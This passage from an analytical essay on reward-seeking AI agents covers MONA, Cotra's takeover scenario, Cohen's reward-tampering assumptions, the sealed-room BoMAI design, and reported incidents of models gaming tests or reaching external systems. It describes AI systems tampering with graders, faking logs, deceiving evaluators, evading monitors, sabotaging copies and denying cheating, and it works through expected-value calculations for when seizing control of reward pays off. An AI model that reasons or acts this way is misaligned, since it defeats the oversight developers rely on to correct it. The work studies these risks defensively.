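which adds up the rewards from that step onwards, giving less weight to later ones. Redwood Research describes an agent that wants only the highest return on its current action. When there is a single reward at the end of the task and no discounting, as is common for language models, every action has the same return, and this agent behaves exactly like an on-episode reward-seeker.

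Maximizing the discounted return and maximizing the episode's total reward can favor different actions when rewards come at several points. Suppose an action can earn 0.10 now or 0.12 three steps later, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The later reward adds 0.12 × 0.9³, or about 0.087, to the action's return, so an agent that cares about the return takes 0.10 now. An agent that wants the highest total for the episode waits for 0.12. Even small technical choices, such as the cap some algorithms place on how strongly training can reinforce any one action, can put the incentives of different actions slightly at odds.

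Caring only about one action doesn't shorten the horizon if the action's return still includes a score that arrives next month. For that, the developer has to change what goes into the return. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed a way to do it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest value of

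r(sᵢ, a) + E[v(sᵢ₊₁)]

where v(sᵢ₊₁) is all the reward still to come. MONA replaces this with

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the results. The researchers prove that an agent with this objective has an incentive to control its present state, its immediate reward and the approval it receives, but no later states or rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it has an incentive to control the later ones too.

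Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on three tasks, the first two with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from Google. In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored each test for correctness but not for difficulty. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it tested only a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. It received less reward in training but did better on high-quality tests that neither agent had seen.

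In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1. The researchers built the data so that income and expenses pointed to the right answer 70% of the time and nationality pointed to it every time. A decision-maker that ignored nationality could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent scored higher because it learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged this. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to its decisions.

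The last task was a small grid in which an agent had to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. An agent could cheat by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the published results of this experiment to compare the methods. The ordinary agent ended up cheating 91.5% of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

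Farquhar and colleagues also varied the horizon in the grid by training agents to look M steps ahead. Longer horizons made cheating more common, but they also helped agents complete the task when the overseer's approval was unreliable.

These results depend on the overseer judging an action by how promising it looks. When the researchers let a frozen copy of the model finish the loan task and used the copy's score as the approval, the agent again learned to pass along the applicant's nationality. The reward once again depended on actual outcomes, which lengthened the agent's horizon. At the extreme, an overseer who watches the whole task and then approves each step according to the result is doing ordinary reinforcement learning.

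Good approval is also hard to produce at scale. Heath replaced the perfect overseer in the grid task with one learned from data. The best version still prevented cheating, but the agent did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes this to too little training, since these runs used at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original runs.

MONA also prevents an agent from learning effective long-term strategies that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025. MONA does not address cheating that takes only one step.

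MONA's weakness for the takeover argument is that approval can teach long-term goals. If an overseer is good at recognising actions that will raise a company's profits over ten years, a model could earn high approval by wanting those profits. Carlsmith doesn't count the predicted profits as part of the incentivized episode, because they have not happened when the update takes place. The episode stays short, but the trained model might not be an on-episode reward-seeker.

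Redwood Research nevertheless suggests using MONA to produce agents that care only about the return on one action. In ordinary use, the developer could then reduce the approval term to almost nothing, so that each action's return equalled the reward for the whole task. In theory the agent would be just as useful, and taking over the world in one action would be almost impossible. But the agent could still coordinate across many actions, and Redwood Research is not much reassured by how difficult that would be.

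Developers can also directly train a model not to pursue goals beyond the current episode. Carlsmith gives the example of a model whose goal is to get gold coins over all time. The developer can offer it a choice between coins in this episode and more coins later, and penalise it for choosing the later coins. This works best before the model understands that it is in training, because after that it could take the early coins to hide its goal.

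### One agent with a one-hour or a one-month horizon

The agent that does one repair job an hour for a single company does 720 jobs in a 30-day month. In the first hour, it could set up hidden access to the grader's test files. Suppose, with invented numbers, that this would lower its first score by 0.05 and raise each of the next 719 by 0.01. The agent is an on-episode reward-seeker in every case, and only the developer's method of assigning reward changes.

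| How the developer assigns reward | What counts for the first hour's actions | Value of the hidden access |
|---|---|---|
| Scores each job separately, and nothing later affects the update | The first score | −0.05 |
| Scores each job, and adds a value estimate with γ = 0.999 per hour | The first score and the discounted later scores | +5.07 |
| Gives one reward at the end of the month, the sum of all 720 scores | All the scores equally | +7.14 |

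The first agent leaves the test files alone. The third loses 0.05 and gains 719 × 0.01 = 7.19, so it sets up the access. The second discounts the later scores, so it gains slightly less, but it makes the same choice.

Suppose instead that the developer scores each job separately but reviews the first score at the end of the month, when the agent could use the hidden access to raise that score by 0.10. The access is then worth 0.10 − 0.05 = +0.05. This agent also looks a month ahead, but it has no interest in the other 719 jobs.

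A takeover that became possible in the third week would be useless to the agent with the one-hour horizon but might be useful to the others. The agents' job instructions are identical, so an inspector could tell them apart only by looking at the code that turns scores into updates. The agent's beliefs also matter. If the developer scores each job separately but the agent thinks a monthly total counts, it will set up the access anyway.

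### How long tasks are in late 2026

The best-known public measure is the 50% time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the time a human needs for software tasks that an AI completes half the time (Fithian, 2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The second figure was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

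*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the figure had reached about a working week for models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that it doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The METR update behind these figures, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that such capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

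If the doubling continued at that rate, models would go from 40-hour tasks to 1,000-hour tasks, about six months of human work, in around 17 months. But equal steps on this scale may not be equally hard. Fithian reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours.

A time horizon measures how long a task would take a human, not how long a model's episode lasts, and a model may be much faster or slower. An agent that works ten times as fast as a person would finish a 1,000-hour task in just over four days. A time horizon also doesn't show what the developer trained the model on. A model trained on thousands of one-hour tasks could turn out to be able to do week-long ones, and its incentivized episode might still be an hour.

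The kind of task also matters. Developers can score verifiable tasks, those whose results can be checked, as soon as the agent finishes. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above its predecessor, Fable 5.1, on these tasks. For work that needs judgement, on which Faisal reports that models still fall short of people, a developer may have to choose between using an overseer's opinion now and waiting months for the real results. Developers would be most tempted to score late when training on such work.

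Little is public about the training itself. The published experiments with small models and a few thousand tokens don't show how the largest companies train. Even Farquhar and colleagues, who ran most of their experiments on a model that anyone could buy access to, say that parts of their training procedure are proprietary.

To work out an agent's horizon, an outsider would need to know the longest gap between an action and the last update that depends on its results. This gap depends on whether value estimates carry over between tasks, how late the company changes scores, and whether it selects models by their long-run results. For its assessment of Mythos 5.2, METR used a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher as well as its own tests. A company could answer questions about an agent's horizon in a similar questionnaire or interview without releasing its training code.

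## Whether seizing control of reward pays within the episode

A short episode protects developers only if the agent can't raise its score by taking over the scoring before the episode ends. The argument that these agents lack takeover motives therefore depends on developers keeping control of the grader, and of everything else that turns the agent's work into a score, throughout the episode.

### Cotra's argument

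The best-known case against this premise is Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures*, in which an imaginary company, Magma, trains a model called Alex on a wide range of tasks and rewards it according to human feedback and other measures of performance. Cotra thinks a takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful systems they can and take only basic precautions, and if this kind of training keeps working until models can do science on their own.

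While Alex is in the lab, humans control its rewards. It scores best by looking safe and helpful, and by manipulating its evaluators where they won't notice. Magma then releases hundreds of thousands or millions of copies to do research. The copies work much faster than people, and they use their results to increase their own numbers and abilities. Magma's staff soon can't follow what the copies are doing, so they have to base rewards on rough signs such as rising profits.

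Alex could then go on pleasing humans or seize control of its rewards. With permanent control, it could give itself the highest possible reward. Humans won't always give it that much, because training only works if better results earn more than worse ones, and because humans make mistakes. As the copies become more capable, an attempt to seize control becomes more likely to succeed, and at some point it offers more expected reward than cooperation.

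What Alex would have to seize depends on what it counts as reward. If it cares about the number stored in Magma's data centre, it could take the building by force, edit the number and stop humans from changing it back. If it cares about certain people entering a high number, it could take them hostage. If it cares about people believing that it does good work, it could invent logs and bug reports to control everything they see of that work.

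In Cotra's scenario, Alex keeps its rewards high indefinitely, so much of what it gains comes after the current episode. An on-episode reward-seeker would value only the reward it gets before its episode ends. If honest work would earn it 0.95 out of 1, seizing control could gain it at most 0.05, however long that control lasted. But it also needs to seize much less, because it only has to prevent a correction until its score is final, whereas Alex has to hold off humanity for good.

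Cold Takes' *Appendices* to the essay describe some of these smaller targets. Alex might edit the record of its actions before evaluators read it, or alter their website so that pressing "thumbs down" stores a "thumbs up". It might bribe an employee with ideas that would lead to a promotion. Cotra is unsure how often a model would try this in the lab, because humans who found out later would probably impose a large penalty. A model that cares about long-term reward might therefore hold back, while one that cares about short-term reward might not. A short horizon thus removes one deterrent against tampering along with the motive for a distant takeover.

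### Six assumptions about an agent that controls its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne reached a conclusion similar to Cotra's in their 2022 article *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Cohen went through the article's assumptions in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two models of its reward, which Cohen calls the distal model (the number on the box) and the proximal model (the number the camera sees). The agent can find out which is right by putting a paper showing a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, so it will conclude that its reward is the number the camera sees.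 It then has a reason to control what the camera sees and to keep everyone else away.

The argument needs six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from. Cohen's example is an agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another and must quickly work out what earns points in each.
2. It plans rationally when it is uncertain, so it runs an experiment if the information is worth the cost. Cohen has designed an agent that doesn't do this, but expects that ordinary progress would produce agents that do.
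3. It doesn't start with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model. A chess program probably has such a bias, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess. An agent that has to understand cameras and computers for its work can represent the proximal model at little extra cost.
4. Experiments are cheap.
5. The agent has a wide enough choice of actions that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward, and it can find that plan.
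6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat less capable opponents at any game it is possible to win. Here the opponents are humans who want to keep some of the world's energy for themselves.

An agent that satisfies all six conditions would never consider its reward safe enough. Cohen says it would choose actions that raised its chance of receiving maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, and might build defences against comets. According to the University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, such an agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food.

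Cohen told Hear This Idea that a sufficiently myopic agent shouldn't behave this way, because the assumption about cheap experiments would fail. An experiment takes up a larger share of the time the agent cares about. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest work earns 0.9 per step, that an experiment uses up one step and earns nothing, and that the agent sees a 50% chance of discovering an easy way to earn 1 per step from then on. If it has H steps, the experiment changes its expected total by

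ΔU = 0.5 × 0.1 × (H − 1) − 0.9

An agent with five steps loses 0.70 and won't run the experiment. An agent with 19 steps breaks even, and one with 720 gains about 35.

This protection is weaker for a language model, which knows about graders from its training data and may not need to experiment. If the model found a way to influence its score in an earlier episode, training will have made that behaviour more likely in later ones. Such an agent could start an episode knowing where its reward comes from, and would only have to gain control of it before the episode ends.

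### Tampering without a takeover

An agent may need very little time to change its reward if the means are readily available. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function, the program that calculates the score, from tampering with the information that program receives. Cohen's piece of paper is an example of tampering with the information. The paper by Everitt and colleagues defines an agent as having an instrumental goal to cause an event if the agent can cause the event and the event would increase its observed reward.

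Their main example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its reward at each step is

R = θ_d × (diamonds in the goal area) + θ_r × (rocks in the goal area)

The developers want diamonds, so the right settings are θ_d = 1 and θ_r = −1. The grid starts with settings that reward rocks, and the agent gets the right ones if it visits the square where the user stands. Two other squares each switch one setting between −1 and 1. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent gets the most reward by setting both to 1 and collecting everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it then receives 3 per step, compared with 1 per step for delivering only the diamond under the right settings.

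Ending the episode early wouldn't do much to prevent tampering here, because the switches are only a few steps away. Tampering helps the agent only if it changes the reward function in time to affect a reward the agent cares about. Everitt and colleagues trace these connections in diagrams, with arrows from the agent's actions through the state of the world to its rewards. The agent may have an instrumental goal to tamper with the reward function if a chain of arrows runs from an action through that function to a reward, and can't have one otherwise.

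One of their remedies changes what the agent maximises. An ordinary agent at step k maximises

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

where Sₜ is the state of the world at a later step t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that step. The remedy replaces this with

Σₜ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

so that the agent judges every later state by the reward function in force now. It then gains nothing directly by installing a more generous function later. It might still want to protect the present function from correction, because a corrected function would change its own later behaviour. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that ignores this effect. In the grid, it leaves the switches alone, lets the user correct it and collects diamonds.

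But such an agent isn't an on-episode reward-seeker, since it doesn't want whatever reward it will actually receive. The remedy could help developers who can choose what their agent maximises, but not those who discover that ordinary training has already produced an agent that wants its score.

### The sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) proposes a design called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, or BoMAI. The agent still seeks its current-episode reward, but the design is meant to remove its opportunity to gain by affecting the outside world.

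BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Nothing can leave the room while the door is shut. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI receives 0 for every remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit.

BoMAI can influence the outside world only through the operator, and the operator can't leave until all the rewards for the episode are final. Even if BoMAI persuaded the operator to build it an army, the army would come too late to raise its reward. The horizon formula given earlier already leaves out everything after the last step, and the room also prevents outside events from affecting the rewards before that step.

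This reasoning has a gap. The agent has to learn how its reward works, and it might conclude that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory ends up holding. It could then try to trick the operator into starting a process that changes that number after the operator leaves the room. If nobody has ever interfered with the memory, this theory fits the agent's past experience as well as the correct one does.

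Their solution is to make the agent prefer theories that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A theory that uses ℓ cells of memory for this gets a starting weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is between 0 and 1. If β is 0.5, a theory that needs 20 extra cells starts with about a millionth of the weight. A theory in which the outside world stands still during the episode needs to keep track only of the room. It can work out what happened elsewhere between episodes, when memory costs nothing. A theory in which outside events change the current reward has to keep track of those events as well, so it needs more.

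Cohen and colleagues call a theory benign if the rewards of an episode don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. Their safety theorem states that

lim_{β→0} P(after some episode, the agent's theory is always benign) = 1

With a severe enough penalty on memory, developers can make it as likely as they want that BoMAI eventually stops predicting any benefit from influencing the outside world. A separate theorem shows that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor who sometimes takes over and chooses its actions.

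These results rest on strong assumptions. The first is that the true description of the world is among the theories the agent considers. The agent would then have to be able to simulate the whole world, so nobody could actually run it. The second is that any theory that is accurate enough but not benign needs more memory than the true one. In support of the second assumption, memory use increases with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public set of test environments, but this is only indirect evidence about theories of the outside world.

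The proof also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. Cohen and colleagues treat this as a routine assumption shared by all results in computer science, but it is close to the point in dispute in the takeover argument. A capable agent that found a software flaw from inside the room could change its reward during the episode, and the theorem wouldn't cover that case. Their design addresses this separately, with a formally verified operating system (one mathematically proven to behave as specified) and no connection to the outside.

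The theorem doesn't give the number of episodes before the agent becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the agent would learn very early that it gets no more reward once the door opens, long before it understood the outside world well enough to make elaborate plans.

The operator is also exposed to the agent throughout the episode. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward, and it would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards. The researchers reply that the operator could avoid the harm by doing nothing after leaving the room, since the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator. They accept that BoMAI might give convincing but wrong answers, but think developers could safely correct this by trial and error.

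Most useful agents work in very different conditions. A software agent with internet access can send messages, buy services and change files on other computers throughout its episode. A developer could approximate the sealed room by running the agent offline and grading its work on a separate system after it has stopped. But an agent that handles a company's email or negotiates with suppliers can't do its job offline. For these agents, whether the premise holds depends on how likely an attempt to seize control of reward is to succeed and how much the agent would risk by trying.

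### When an attempt is worth the risk

Suppose that reward runs from 0 to 1 and that an on-episode reward-seeker expects a if it cooperates. If it tries to seize control of its reward, it succeeds with probability q and gets 1. If it fails, it gets f. Carlsmith's comparison between seizing power and the best alternative then becomes

q × 1 + (1 − q) × f > a

Subtracting f from both sides and dividing by 1 − f gives

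q > (a − f)/(1 − f)

Here q is the probability that the agent gains control in time and keeps it until its score is final. If developers always catch a failed attempt before the episode ends and give it 0, then f = 0 and the rule reduces to q > a, where a is the score the agent expects from honest work. An agent that expects 0.95 from honest work would need more than a 95% chance of success for an attempt to raise its expected score, while one that expects 0.10 would need more than a 10% chance.

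The same agent could therefore be safe on one task and dangerous on another. Suppose it does 1,000 software repairs and expects a score of 0.95 on 980 of them, but only 0.10 on the other 20, which are nearly impossible. On any repair, it has a 20% chance of tampering with the grader successfully. It will leave the grader alone on the 980 easy repairs and attack it on all 20 hard ones, succeeding about four times. Its average expected score is 0.933, so a developer who looked only at the average would think the agent wouldn't try tampering without a 93% chance of success.

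Redwood Research expects some agents of this kind to make brazen attempts to rescue a failing task, and notes that current models seem especially prone to misbehave when a task is very ambitious or impossible. It attributes much of the misbehaviour one researcher saw in Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to the difficulty and scope of the tasks. The rule predicts this pattern for a reward-seeker, but a model could also cheat on hard tasks because it has learned to do so whenever honest methods fail.

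The cost of failure matters as much as the difficulty of the task.

| Expected score from honest work (a) | Score after a failed attempt (f) | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.10 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.95 | 0.94 | 17% |
| 0.10 | −1 | 55% |

If nobody notices a failed attempt, the agent can go back to work and lose only a little time. An agent with an expected score of 0.95 might still get 0.94 after failing, so a 17% chance of success would be enough to make the attempt worthwhile. If developers can instead give a failed attempt a score of −1, the required chance of success on the hard task rises from 10% to 55%.

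An audit the next morning deters the agent only if the developer uses it to change the score, but doing so gives the agent an extra day to seize control. Fast detection avoids this trade-off.

Cotra expects that punishing Alex whenever humans catch it would mostly teach it to avoid actions they might catch, and that a quick and decisive coup would still give it the most reward. Under the rule, the penalties lower f and make Alex wait for a higher q, but it would still attempt a coup once q is high enough.

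Developers can also raise a. If the software agent received 0.5 for honestly reporting that it can't repair a program, a 20% chance of tampering successfully would no longer tempt it on the 20 hard jobs. But it would also give up on any repair from which it expected a reward below 0.5.

### Whether modest wants are enough

Satiation means giving an agent most of what it wants, so that it has little to gain by subversion. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that needs only a few paperclips and can get nearly everything it wants without seizing power. Redwood Research thinks that many fitness-seekers are similarly easy to satisfy. Developers can give a high score at almost no expense, because a score is only a number.

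Suppose the developer promises the agent a reward of at least 0.99 on every task, but 0 if someone catches it undermining human control. If the agent believes the promise, an attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 99%, even on the impossible repairs. Everitt and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, an agent has no incentive to tamper with a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state.

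Guaranteeing an agent high reward makes it harder for developers to use reward to get good work. Cotra argues that training couldn't improve Alex, her hypothetical model, if it always received the maximum. A developer could limit guaranteed high scores to tasks that aren't used for training, and keep a small bonus for good work. If the agent gets 0.98 for cooperating and up to 0.02 more for quality, it still has a reason to do well, but the incentive is only a fiftieth as strong as on the full scale. Redwood Research accepts that giving agents enough reward to satisfy them might make them less useful. It also warns that an agent with other, more ambitious goals might then pursue those instead.

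Redwood Research doubts that satiation can last mainly because of what it calls outcome enforcement. An agent that wants something modest still wants to be sure of getting it, and a sufficiently capable agent might consider force more reliable than human promises. Suppose the developer promises a score of 1, but the agent sees a 3% chance that a human will make a mistake, change the policy or lose control of the company. Cooperating has an expected score of 0.97. If the agent is 98% sure it can seize the grader and hold it, it will do so, even though this raises its expected score by only 0.01.

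This weakens the case for relying on modest wants, because an agent that values nothing else has no reason to give up even a gain of 0.01 to leave humans in charge. Cohen's example of an agent that guards against comets extends this reasoning. A small possible gain makes a takeover attempt less attractive only if the attempt is risky, and the risk shrinks as the agent becomes more capable.

Redwood Research is nevertheless somewhat sceptical that on-episode reward-seeking would directly motivate an agent to take over the world, and thinks enforcement is more likely if an agent cares about longer-term success. An agent with a one-hour episode only needs to control its grader for the last few minutes, whereas one whose score stays open to correction for a month might have to keep humans from intervening for the whole month, which could require much more power.

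Satiation and outcome enforcement are compatible if they apply at different levels of ability. If an agent has a 50% chance of seizing control, for example, a credible promise of 0.99 reward gives it more expected reward than an attempt would. Once its chance of success exceeds its confidence in the promise, the promise no longer deters it. Developers can delay that point by keeping their promises. Redwood Research warns that agents which learn during deployment will probably find out if developers have lied to them about reward, and will stop believing later offers.

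Redwood Research also considers a case where a less capable agent starts unmonitored copies of itself on the company's computers. The agent must then either hide the copies or expect humans to find them and correct it, which might push it towards more serious subversion. This pressure would be weak for an on-episode reward-seeker if humans were likely to find the copies only after the episode ended, but stronger if discovery could lower the current score.

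### Evidence of tampering

Experiments have shown for some years that models sometimes interfere with their scoring when they can. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious gaming, from flattering users to altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had never had in training. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials (about 0.14%). The rate is low, but the model had generalised from milder gaming to changing the reward itself.

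By 2025, models that nobody had deliberately trained to cheat on their tests were doing so. METR reported that June that o3, when asked to write a faster program, searched through the running test for the answer the scoring software had already calculated and returned it instead of computing it. It also disabled a step that the software needed to time the program correctly. Both tricks increase reward within the task, so even a model with a very short horizon would have a reason to use them.

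The 2026 incidents involved access to computers outside the task. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI found that the model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and paused access to the model while it built better tests.

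According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), an unreleased OpenAI model accessed external systems in August during internal tests of its hacking ability. The company tightened network access restrictions and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI's November account, *Managing frontier AI risk*, describes another pause in training and evaluating its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. This brings its training closer to Cohen's sealed room, though the agents that customers use still need to reach the outside world.

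A model might gain internet access just to finish a task, without trying to seize control of reward, so these incidents are weak evidence about motive. They are better evidence about q, because they show that a model can sometimes get past restrictions its developers expected to hold. No model in these incidents kept its developers from correcting a score, which a lasting seizure of reward would require.

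In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Paul Christiano warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano is a pioneer of training AI systems with human feedback and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He defined a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and make the important decisions on Earth, and a person who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person against the US military.

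*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the worry that training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. That description fits on-episode reward-seekers, but also schemers and models that want reward over a longer period. Christiano's warning therefore doesn't show that a model with a short horizon would take over, but it does challenge the assumption that developers have years before any model could.

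Christiano also suggests, in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), that an AI system could make itself harder to stop by recruiting human allies and creating confusion about whether an AI system, a technology company or a government was causing a crisis. If an on-episode reward-seeker's score became final in an hour, it would only need the confusion to keep people from correcting the score until then.

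Better grading would reduce the opportunities for tampering. According to Patel's (2026) summary in *Paul Christiano*, Christiano thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. Beyond that, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control a superintelligence.

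## Whether the agent cares about its copies and later episodes

Even with a secure grader and short episodes, the argument fails if the agent wants more than the reward of its own episode. An agent that values its copies' reward as its own could gain from a takeover long after its episode ends, because the copies would still be collecting reward.

### Whose reward counts as "mine"

People rarely need to ask what "I" refers to, because each person has one body and one life, but a language model can run as thousands of instances at once, and its developer may later release a new model under the same name. *This Is So Claude!* (2026), a paper on how people recognise an AI's character, mentions research that distinguishes six possible boundaries for an AI self, including a single instance, the weights and a lineage of models.

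For an agent that wants reward, the meaning of "my reward" depends on which boundary it uses. Suppose a copy of the repair agent finds a flaw in the grader and could describe it in a code library that other copies will read. Writing the note would lower its own score by 0.02 and raise the score of every later job that uses the library by 0.01. This copy has 20 more jobs today, other copies with the same weights will do 1,000, and the next version of the model will do 5,000.

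| What the agent counts as itself | Scores it adds up | Value of writing the note |
|---|---|---|
| Its current episode | This job | −0.02 |
| This instance | This job and 20 more | +0.18 |
| All instances of these weights | This job and 1,020 more | +10.18 |
| Every model of the same name | This job and 6,020 more | +60.18 |

In all four cases the developer scores each job separately, so the incentivized episode is one job and only the agent's idea of itself changes. Even an agent that identifies with its instance is not an on-episode reward-seeker, because one instance may work through many separately scored jobs. Redwood Research describes the boundary in terms of allies, the actions that work unconditionally towards the same thing as the current action. For an on-episode reward-seeker, these are only the actions that share its reward.

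The wider boundaries also make a takeover worth more to the agent. Suppose the copies will do a million jobs at an average score of 0.90, and a takeover would let them score 1 on every job. An agent that adds up all these scores would value the takeover at 100,000. The hidden weakness in the monitoring software, which raised the chance of a takeover by 0.01 percentage points, would then be worth 10 to the agent, against a loss of only 0.02.

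### Why training may keep the agent's concern narrow

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, discussed this question with Christiano online after Cotra published her 2022 essay. Ngo doubted that models would come to want reward early in their development, but argued that a model that did want it would deceive people only to get reward in its current episode, because training never reinforces attempts to get more reward in other episodes.

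In the prisoner's dilemma game described earlier, cooperating raised the next round's reward, but the update credited that gain to whatever the agent did in the next round. Ordinary training therefore taught the agent to defect unless some other part of the process selected for longer-term reward.

Ngo considered whether a model might still learn to want reward in general, without tying it to any episode. He compared such a model to a person who cares about genetic fitness but doesn't distinguish their own from another species'. Ngo later thought it plausible that models would want reward within the episode, or would want something else in the long term and seek reward as a means to it, but was sceptical that they would want unlimited reward for its own sake.

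Christiano thought reward-seeking much more likely than Ngo did, but he also expected training to discourage an agent from giving up reward for things outside its score. Ngo suggested that, because developers train on only some episodes, an agent that wants reward should try to persuade people to include its episode in the training data. Christiano replied that the agent is updated only on the included episodes, where any reward it gave up to get included counts against it. Training therefore favours an agent that acts as if its episode will be used for training.

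Ngo then asked whether an agent that knows its data will be used only if it misbehaves badly would misbehave just enough for its data to be used. Christiano answered that the misbehaviour would get a low score, so the update would teach the agent to ignore its influence on which episodes developers use. The same reasoning applies to an agent that gives up some of its score to help another copy.

Some training methods even reward an agent for harming its copies. In the update rule described at the start, b is often the average score of several copies attempting the same task. If four copies each score 0.8, b is 0.8 and the update reinforces none of their behavior. If one copy sabotages the other three so that they score 0, b falls to 0.2 and the saboteur's R − b rises to 0.6. Redwood Research suggests that such training could produce agents that want to outscore their copies, which would make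 them less likely to collude. This pressure exists only if a copy can affect the others.

### The case of a confession

Anders Woodruff and Alex Mallen argue in *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* (2026) that when episodes affect one another, training tends to punish concern for reward beyond the current episode. One of their examples is confession training, a version of which OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) introduced as an early proof of concept. After its main answer, the model produces a second output that reports whether it broke instructions or took unintended shortcuts. Nothing in the confession can change the reward for the main answer, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*. OpenAI researchers quoted in Willison (2026) compare this to a tip line where informers keep what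 they gained by misbehaving.

Suppose the repair agent has cheated by recognising the tests and has received a score of 1. The developer then asks whether it cheated. A confession scores 1. A denial scores 1 if the judge believes it and 0 if not, and the judge believes 30% of denials. An on-episode reward-seeker expects a score of 1 for confessing and 0.3 for denying, so it confesses.

An agent that cares about every instance of its weights has a further reason not to confess. If it confessed, the developer would fix the flaw in the tests, and 500 later copies would each lose the 0.1 that the flaw adds to their scores, or 50 in total. Denying has a 30% chance of preventing the fix, which is worth 15 on average. The agent expects 15.3 from denying and 1 from confessing, so it denies.

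If half the attempts in training are confessions and half are denials, the average score b is 0.65, so R − b is 0.35 for a confession and averages −0.35 for a denial. Training weakens the computations that led to the denials, including concern for later copies.

Woodruff and Mallen expect interactions of this kind to become more common. Several instances may work on the same code while the developer scores each on its own part, so an instance that helps the others has less time for its own work. An agent could also try to influence an evaluator, change which tasks come next or leave clues for later copies. Monitors will sometimes catch these attempts, and even successful ones use effort that could have raised the agent's current score.

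Published results on confessions are consistent with models caring only about the current episode. According to eWEEK, models broke the rules and then failed to confess in about 4.4% of cases, averaged over OpenAI's evaluations. OpenAI researchers found that models were more likely to fail to confess when they had been confused about the task than when they had misbehaved on purpose. A model protecting its copies' opportunities to cheat would probably do the opposite, because it would have more reason to hide deliberate cheating.

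The results also fit a model that has learned to be honest when asked for a confession. They don't show what a model would do if it knew that confessing would lower later copies' scores, the case in which the two kinds of reward-seeker differ.

### Why a wider concern might survive

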